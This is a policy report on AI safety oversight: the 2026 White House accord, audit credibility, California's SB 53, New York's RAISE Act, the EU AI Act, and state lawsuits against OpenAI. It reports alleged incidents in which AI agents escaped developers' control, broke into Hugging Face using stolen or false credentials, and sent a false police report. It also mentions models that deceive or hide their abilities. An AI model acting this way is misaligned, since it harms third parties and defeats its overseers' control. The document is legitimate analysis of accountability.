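An insurer or customer who wants to know whether an AI company follows its own safety rules needs someone to check. Six companies promised to pay for such checks on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

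*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump posted the accord on Truth Social, his social network. It is only two pages long, and signatures fill one of them.

### The four layers

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. It has four layers, according to the wording printed in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*:

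1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

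The first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also ensure that their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways, as models did in the incidents of summer 2026. Privacy is not listed, and although a company could add it because the list is open-ended, an auditor could complete an audit without checking whether a model has memorised people's home addresses.

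The second layer depends on whether executives listen. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dismissed staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The board committee is supposed to prevent this by giving the internal team someone other than executives to take concerns to. How well that works will depend on the directors. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg has long held most of the shareholders' votes, so even a director with no other tie to the company needs his support to stay on the board.

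The words "as intended" in the third layer mean that the auditor takes the company's intentions as given. The first of the two invented hospitals intended to tolerate leaks in up to 0.5% of conversations, and its chatbot leaked in 0.12%, so an auditor would have to report that its controls were operating as intended. Similarly, a developer could design a filter to stop nearly all dangerous requests, pass its audit, and still have a product whose safeguards a persistent user can get around, as happened on all four platforms in GAO's covert test. The accord does not stop an auditor from asking whether the controls are good enough, but a company that wants an easy audit can leave that question out of the work it pays for.

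### "Morally binding"

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not enforceable in this report's terms, though Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, and Duball notes that the White House announced no mechanism to uphold it.

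Trump listed agencies that could deal with bad actors: the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. He left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies that deceive consumers. Five days later, he picked the FTC's chairman to help lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had approved its model, the FTC might have a case, but it would rest on consumer law that predates the accord. The FTC would have a much weaker case against a company that quietly skipped the audit.

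The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026). The accord itself gives the task force no penalty to impose on a company that does not report them.

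Opinions of the accord differ mostly over what should come next. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but sees other questions as still open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. The summer incidents support both sides in part. Concern for their reputations may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose more than they had promised, but it did not prevent the incidents.

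### The dates agreed in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force and the six companies met and agreed on five deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them from a White House statement.

| What each company committed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
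| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These are a real improvement on the 2023 commitments because a company without an auditor on 1 January has clearly failed, whereas nobody could say when a company had failed to "work toward" sharing information. The last item is weaker because a company that only has to "aim" for a meeting can miss it without breaking its word.

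Companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no agreed standards to audit against. The standards are also "internal", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so each of the six companies could set a different minimum. An auditor might usefully spend January commenting on a client's draft standards, but would then be judging controls they had helped design.

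Stan points out that the companies set no deadline for the auditors. A board committee could easily meet on 31 January to review compliance without any findings from them.

### What makes an audit credible

The most detailed criticism of the accord comes from Desai (2026), whose firm, Schellman, provides accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, she argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Schellman would probably gain business if the rules demanded accreditation, and *Fortune* discloses above and within the article that the firm provides accredited assessments.

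Her main point is still correct, and anyone can check it against the accord's four layers. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, also notes that the accord names no auditors. Her interest matters more for the remedy, because strict accreditation rules would suit established assurance firms but could shut out small research groups that know more about how models misbehave.

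Most of what Desai asks for can be summarized as six tests. An audit is more credible if the auditor works to defined criteria, is independent of the audited body, is competent, can see the evidence, is free to publish unfavorable findings, and is reviewed by someone else. The table uses these tests to compare a GAO audit of a federal agency with an audit that meets the accord's minimum.

| Test | GAO audit of an agency | Audit under the accord |
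|---|---|---|
| Defined criteria | Laws, OMB memoranda or published good practice | The company's own intentions, with minimum standards due in January |
| Independence | The agency can neither choose nor dismiss GAO | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
| Competence | Professional standards for staff, plus outside experts | No minimum qualifications |
| Access to evidence | A legal right to records, enforceable in court | Whatever the contract allows |
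| Freedom to publish | Most reports are public, without classified or dangerous details | Reports go to a board committee |
| Review of the auditor | Outside peer review at least every three years | None required |

GAO does better on paper in every row, but it has these advantages only when it audits the government. An auditor hired by an AI developer could see test results and training data that GAO has no right to demand. A company-paid audit may therefore have far better access to evidence than GAO, provided that the contract grants it. A more restrictive contract could limit the auditor to reading policies and interviewing managers, which is roughly the access GAO had to eight developers in 2024.

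**Criteria and scope** give a company its easiest way to shape the result without anyone acting dishonestly. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope, tests only what it covers and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for approval of the whole system. The amount of testing matters too. Suppose an auditor picks 60 alerts at random from a developer's monitoring system and finds that staff handled every one properly. The auditor can then be 95% confident only that staff mishandle fewer than about 5% of all alerts. If the system produces 10,000 alerts a year, staff could be mishandling nearly 500 of them. An honest report would include that figure, but a customer who read only the word "effective" would miss it.

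The accord's weakest point is auditor independence, because an auditor that displeases the company paying it may lose the contract. The accord has only six signatories, so an audit firm that specialises in frontier models has few other potential customers.

Pollution auditing offers good evidence that this problem is serious and that a different arrangement can reduce it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about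 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the source of the money alone. The lesson is also harder to apply to AI because pollution is easier to recheck than AI safety. A second inspector can measure the same chimney the next day, while two competent evaluators may disagree about what a model's behaviour means. This difference gives little reason to think company-paid auditors are safer to rely on in AI, since an auditor can bias a judgement more easily than a measurement.

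Even a company that wants a tough audit may struggle to find auditors with the right skills. Trump said, with some justification, that outsiders find it very hard to get into these models because they are so complex. Desai writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and weigh evidence. Neither group can necessarily do the other's job. A team that understands only controls might confirm that a developer tests every model for hacking ability but not notice that the test is too easy.

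A federal oversight board already inspects the auditors of publicly traded companies, but no one has that role for AI auditors under the accord.

### An invented example: a favourable audit

In this invented example, a developer says that its new model is unlikely to help anyone break into a power company's network. It hires an evaluator and lets them read its unpublished test records. The evaluator agrees that the risk is low, because the model is poor at hacking and could do little harm even if someone got past its filters. But the unpublished records show that the filters let through 30 of 200 dangerous test requests (15%).

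A customer who heard only that an outside evaluator had agreed with the developer would be misled, because the conclusion holds only while the model is bad at hacking. The developer may release a model that is better at it within months, and the risk could then be much higher even with the same filters.

The evaluator's report also depends on the question in the contract. Suppose the developer designed its filters to stop 80% of such requests, and they do. An evaluator who checks only whether the filters work as intended would have to pass them, but one who may ask whether they would be good enough for a stronger model could fail them on the same evidence.

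Someone who worked only from published documents, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the 2023 commitments, would never learn about the 15%. This is the best argument for giving auditors private access. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings, which here would include the filters' failure rate. The developer could reasonably refuse to publish the 30 requests because they would help attackers, but the rate alone would help them much less. If the two sides disagreed about what to redact, a second evaluator could read the full text and report whether the redactions change what a reader would conclude.

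### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company could also hire a firm to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Its criteria are public and the same for everyone. The company needs an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, a process for assessing risks, assessments of how its systems affect people, internal audits and regular management reviews. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls listed in the standard.

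The certifier first examines the documents and then checks, on site or remotely, whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. The client pays the certifier, as under the accord, but accreditation bodies check the certifiers, so the system meets the requirement that someone review the auditor.

The certificate confirms that a management system exists, meets the standard and operates within a stated scope. The certifier does not try to make the chatbot leak patient records. The standard also sets no maximum leak rate, so both invented hospitals could be certified. The stated scope matters too, because a certificate for one product or division does not cover the rest of the company.

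Certification still has some value. An organisation with no list of its AI systems and nobody in charge of them would fail, and plenty of harm starts with those gaps. A hospital choosing between two chatbot suppliers could reasonably require a certificate and ask for test results as well.

Some newer schemes try to combine audits of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI. Desai describes one from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that sets standards for AI agents. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, with tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Repeated testing suits the technology better than an annual visit because a developer can replace a model several times a year. But Desai warns that better methods do not guarantee a credible result if the assessors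 lack expertise or independence.

### Government evaluators

Some of these weaknesses disappear if the government does the testing, since no company pays it. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes combining rigorous internal evaluation, assessment by qualified third parties and government testing, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. For the most advanced models, Microsoft wants government testing to be mandatory before release. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in such a rule, because it would apply first to whichever developers are ahead. Even so, the proposal is notable because it is stricter than the accord, which Microsoft did not join.

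The federal government already has an evaluator, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which several developers have agreed to work with. But the center's leaders report, through the commerce secretary, to a president who signed the accord and has said that AI companies should police themselves. If the center found that a signatory's model was dangerous, the finding would embarrass the White House as well as the company.

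The task force is even closer to the companies. At the meeting on 3 December, it joined them in repeating the government's view that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That view may be accurate, but issuing joint reassurances with the companies will make it awkward for the task force to criticise them later.

Formal rules would help, for example on who may see the centre's results before publication and who may ask for changes. The centre is part of a federal agency, so GAO could also examine whether officials altered or delayed any findings, though it might be unable to sue for records of the classified work.

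## Laws that already give risk frameworks legal force

The White House accord sets no penalty for companies that break it, but governments have given other frameworks legal force in four ways. In the United States, Congress and the president have required federal agencies to follow NIST's security standards. Texas shields some companies that follow the Generative AI Profile. California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union (EU) lets developers use a code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act.

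A hypothetical example shows how much these laws differ. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue publishes a safety framework in which it promises to test, before every release, whether the new model could break into a power company's network on its own. When a rival announces a launch date, the developer skips the test and releases its model early. Nobody is hurt, but a former employee tells a newspaper about the skipped test.

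### Federal agencies and NIST's security standards

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and computer systems, including systems that contractors run for it. Agencies must follow standards that the Commerce Department issues based on NIST's work. One of these standards requires agencies to choose their protections from a NIST catalogue, so a document written by a non-regulatory body binds most of the federal government.

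An agency's inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates the agency's security every year. OMB oversees compliance and can restrict what an agency spends on information technology. That penalty is awkward to use because an agency with weak security may need to spend more.

President Trump's Executive Order 13800, of 11 May 2017, required every agency head to use the Cybersecurity Framework and to report within 90 days on the agency's risks, including those it had chosen to accept. A year later, OMB and the Department of Homeland Security rated the cybersecurity programmes of 71 of 96 agencies as "at risk" or "high risk". Officials thus learned more about the agencies than they did about most private sectors, but the ratings also show that most agencies still had weak security after the framework became compulsory.

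The order gave outsiders no right to sue, and a president can revoke it at any time. The 2014 act is harder to remove because Congress would have to repeal it.

Neither text applies to the developer that skipped its test, because the developer is not an agency. An agency that built the model into one of its own systems without assessing security would have to answer to its inspector general and OMB.

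The developer could still be sued over a government contract. Suppose it had told an agency that it ran the test, and the agency paid for the model partly for that reason. The Justice Department could then sue under the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute against defrauding the government. It would have to prove that the developer knew the statement was false, or recklessly ignored the truth, and that the statement mattered to the decision to pay. The developer could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The former employee could also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

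Such cases already exist for cybersecurity. In 2022 the rocket manufacturer Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a suit by a former cybersecurity director, who said it had misled the government about its compliance with security requirements in its contracts. Because of the settlement, no court made a final ruling on the claim.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, contains a safe harbour that names the Generative AI Profile.

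The act's duties are narrow. Among other things, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. The state attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix the violation. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. Violations that continue incur further daily penalties.

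A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through means such as user feedback or red-teaming. An internal review also counts, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework.

Substantial compliance with the Profile is hard to define because none of its suggested actions is compulsory. A Texas judge may therefore have to set a minimum, which NIST declined to do. Because the law refers to the latest version of the Profile, NIST also changes a legal defence in Texas when it revises the Profile, without a vote of the state legislature.

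The safe harbour probably matters less than it appears to, because the act punishes only intentional conduct. A company that deliberately built a chatbot to encourage suicide would already know this before any internal review. The defence makes more sense for a large company in which one team acted badly and the compliance staff caught it. Even then, the company could often avoid a penalty by fixing the problem within the 60 days allowed.

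Skipping a promised test does not violate the Texas act. The attorney general would have to prove that the developer intended one of the prohibited harms, but the developer in the example only wanted to launch before its rival. The state's general law against deceptive trade practices would be a more promising basis for a case.

Colorado's 2024 act gave the AI RMF a more useful role. It required developers and users of AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. A company can breach a duty of care by accident, so it has more reason to want a defence than a company that can be liable only for what it intended. As Dhiman notes, Colorado recognised the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. To use this defence, the company had to find and fix the violation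 as well as follow a framework.

Legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, and the state repealed and replaced it that year. A company that adopted the AI RMF to qualify for the old defence cannot assume that the replacement gives it the same credit. The old act dealt with discrimination, so it would not have covered the skipped test, which concerned hacking.

### Publishing a safety framework and following it

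California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes a company's own promises legally binding. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, calls it the first U.S. law to regulate developers of frontier models. As enacted, its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year.

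Each of these companies must write a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects model weights and how it handles models it uses only internally. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests. It may change the framework, but must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

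Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore has all three parts of an enforceable rule, though it would lose its force if Congress overrode state AI laws.

The skipped test is the kind of violation this law covers. California's attorney general would have to prove that the published framework promised the test and that the developer released the model without it, but not that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that much about every 26 minutes. If the developer had also falsely reported that it ran the test, the attorney general could seek a second penalty, for a total of $2 million, though the publicity might cost the developer more than the fines.

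SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that breaks into a power company's network could plausibly cause that much damage. The law probably would not cover a broken promise to check whether a chatbot reveals patients' test results, because such a leak could not cause harm on that scale. Most of the privacy harms that concerned GAO's expert panel also fall below these thresholds.

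New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, with a start date of 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer could face these penalties for skipping its test in February 2027, but not in December 2026. New York also provided for an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers, so officials other than prosecutors will read the frameworks.

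#### A real dispute over a published promise

A dispute similar to the invented example arose in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

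OpenAI said it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests while it developed better ones.

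Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model, not in the safety report published with it. That criticism seems fair, since a company that explains its promise only after acting can choose the explanation that suits what it did.

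The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. If it sued, it would have to persuade a court of what OpenAI had promised, and then make a case about an ability that the company itself could measure only indirectly. The hypothetical case is much easier because the promise is clear and the developer ran no test. A company with careful lawyers will probably write promises more like OpenAI's.

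### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Unlike the American state laws, the EU's AI Act requires testing even if a company has not promised to do it. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models, including those behind the main chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks (large-scale risks to things like public health and safety), and report serious incidents.

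Dhiman explains that a deal in May 2026 delayed other parts of the EU's act, postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and those for AI in products such as machinery to August 2028. The same deal added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, aimed at AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who did not consent. The ban is one of the few rules anywhere that directly address a safety harm listed in the Generative AI Profile.

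The act is written in general terms, so developers need a way to know when they have done enough. The strongest protection comes from following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A company that follows one has a presumption of compliance, so the Commission must assume the company meets the duties the standard covers unless the Commission can show otherwise.

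Until such a standard exists for general-purpose models, developers may rely on a code of practice published in July 2025. The code does not create the same presumption, although people sometimes say it does. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes it as voluntary guidance for demonstrating compliance. Developers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

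That chapter asks for more than California does. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, signatories must:

- set tiers of systemic risk and criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable;
- carry out model evaluations that are at least state of the art;
- estimate how likely and how severe each systemic risk is;
- give several independent evaluators free access to the model;
- keep a model off the market, or restrict or withdraw it, if the risk is unacceptable.

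They must also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it. California's attorney general may need a subpoena to see anything beyond the published version.

The code still leaves the company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, at least at first. Kyrychenko and colleagues complain that rules on AI describe the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little practical guidance on carrying one out. The AI RMF has the same weakness. But under the code, unlike the AI RMF, a European official can read the company's criteria and object to them.

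For the skipped test, the Commission would have to show that the developer intentionally or negligently failed to evaluate its model properly. The broken promise would be useful evidence, but the developer would have had the same duty even if it had deleted the promise from its website beforehand. If the developer had run different tests that covered the same risk, the Commission could find no breach, whereas California could still penalise it for breaking its promise, however good those tests were.

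The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer that is $600 million, or 600 times the maximum for one violation in California. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose these fines. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could hurt the company more than a fine if it is competing closely with a rival.

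### Who could act on the skipped test

The table compares the possible cases. It includes California's Unfair Competition Law, a general law on business conduct, because the state used it to sue OpenAI.

| Law | Who can act | What they must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal information security law | OMB, against agencies only | An agency failed to secure its own system | Restrictions on the agency's technology spending |
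| Texas AI act | Texas attorney general | The developer intended a prohibited harm | $200,000 per violation, plus daily penalties if it continues |
| California SB 53 | California attorney general | The published framework promised the test and the developer skipped it | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | New York attorney general | A breach of the act after it takes effect | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
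| EU AI Act | European Commission | The developer did not evaluate the model adequately, through intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | The promise was likely to mislead the public, or the conduct was otherwise unlawful or unfair | $2,500 per violation |

More than one of these authorities could act on the same release. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that penalties can accumulate when a single decision breaks several laws. The developer's European fine, though, would be far larger than the maximum for a single violation under any of the other laws.

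These authorities also have to find out that the company skipped the test. In the example, they know because a former employee talked. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and that protection may help enforcement as much as the penalty does. Without a source inside the company, an official can't easily tell from the published framework and the new model that nobody ran the test.

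### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The suit closely resembles the skipped-test example. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, although it had removed protections, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broken its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.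 Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has had little chance to answer them in court. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The gap between 80 and 27 could come partly from different ways of counting incidents. It would be more serious if OpenAI withheld incidents that it had itself classed as losses of control.

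#### The legal claims

Bonta makes several separate claims. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts those under the Unfair Competition Law into three groups:

- OpenAI acted deceptively, both in its statements about safety and because its agents used stolen or false credentials to enter other organisations' systems.
- It acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk.
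- It created a public nuisance, which in California means an interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

The claim about safety statements depends on what OpenAI promised, but the nuisance claim could succeed even against a company that had never published a safety policy. The nuisance claim is less certain, because the law of public nuisance dates from 1872 and a court will have to decide whether risky AI testing counts as a public nuisance.

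Bonta is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, largely because it counted individual communications, such as brochures, as violations. An old law with a small penalty per violation can therefore cost a company more than SB 53 would, if the company misled enough people.

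Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he is seeking court orders on how the company tests its models. These orders may matter more than the money, because a judge who granted them would be setting binding safety rules for one developer, which SB 53 does not do for any developer.

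#### Why SB 53 is not in the caption

The case is much closer to AI safety than to ordinary consumer fraud, so it is surprising that the caption does not mention SB 53. The law as enacted may fit the facts badly. It requires companies to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack. Companies must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They must follow their published frameworks even if nobody is hurt, but this duty does not cover internal policies left out of those frameworks.

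OpenAI seems to have thought SB 53 too weak. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The investigation also shows how hard it can be to get evidence. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. According to the complaint, the company responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If that is accurate, a state with subpoena power had obtained little more than GAO got by simply asking developers in 2024. But Bonta can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, and the lawsuit gives him further ways to demand documents and question witnesses.

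### Other suits under general laws

Other states have also relied on laws that predate generative AI. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Boone, the states allege that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia and violence. SB 53 was not written for such harms, which affect one user at a time.

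A coalition of 15 states has demanded more openness from OpenAI about the July breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a demand pressures a company but imposes no penalty.

Private groups are using the same law as Bonta. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They describe AI agents trying to hack a university's digital library and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties. These groups may find it harder to prove their own losses than to prove that the incidents happened.

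### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

The main objection to safe harbours is that a company can earn protection by producing documents instead of reducing harm. The first of the two invented hospitals could show that it had followed the AI RMF and still launch a chatbot that leaked patient data. If a state protected every hospital that followed the framework, those patients could lose their claims against the hospital.

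Supporters can reply that documenting risks is useful in itself. It helps a company find some of them, and prosecutors can later learn from the records what the company knew. A legislature can also require more than documentation, as Texas and Colorado did. Texas requires the company to discover the violation, and Colorado required it to fix the violation as well.

These conditions answer much of the objection, but after something has gone wrong they help the company more than the person harmed. They also don't settle who has followed the framework, and a court with no minimum standard to apply may judge by the amount of documentation. A safe harbour that required a particular test and a maximum failure rate would be much harder to satisfy with documentation alone, but the legislature would have to choose the rate.

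Older safe harbours could provide some evidence on whether such laws make anyone safer. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Researchers would need to compare breaches at Ohio businesses with those at similar businesses in states without the defence.

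### Do publication duties encourage low promises?

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its promises but lets it decide how much to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called OpenAI's alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". As he describes it, a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

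The law may discourage ambitious promises. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to a specific level of risk. A competitor that had promised to "take appropriate measures" would have been almost impossible to accuse. The hypothetical developer could also have avoided a California penalty by removing the test from its framework before the launch and publishing its reasons.

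One reply is that if a company dropped a hacking test just before a release, customers, journalists and rival developers would see the change, and the company would have to explain it. Companies also cannot leave out difficult subjects, since the law lists what the framework must cover. And the approach suits a field in which nobody agrees on the right tests, because officials can enforce a company's promise without first deciding what level of safety is enough.

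The reply is convincing for a company that cares about its reputation and has made specific promises. It is weaker for vague promises, which attract less attention than broken ones. New York's legislature tried to address this problem in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before the governor's changes. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its safety plan said. Under such a rule, a developer gains much less by promising little, but a court has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

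## How Congress could make the frameworks binding

The rule that New York dropped would have left judges to decide which risks were unreasonable. Congress could give that job to a regulator with technical staff. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would do so: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one. A fourth proposal, a bipartisan House bill, would require federal agencies to use NIST's AI guidelines.

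### The three frontier bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes that version as requiring developers to write safety frameworks, publish a report with each new model and report incidents. The Commerce Department would license outside verifiers and could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company. The bill would cover only developers that spend heavily on AI research and development, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office.

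Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the new version, though the two are still talking. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, so a verifier comparing the hypothetical developer's records with its own framework could catch the skipped hacking test only if the framework had promised it. The fine might also be too small to matter much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a discussion draft the same two sponsors released in June set it at $1 million per violation. That amount equals California's maximum.

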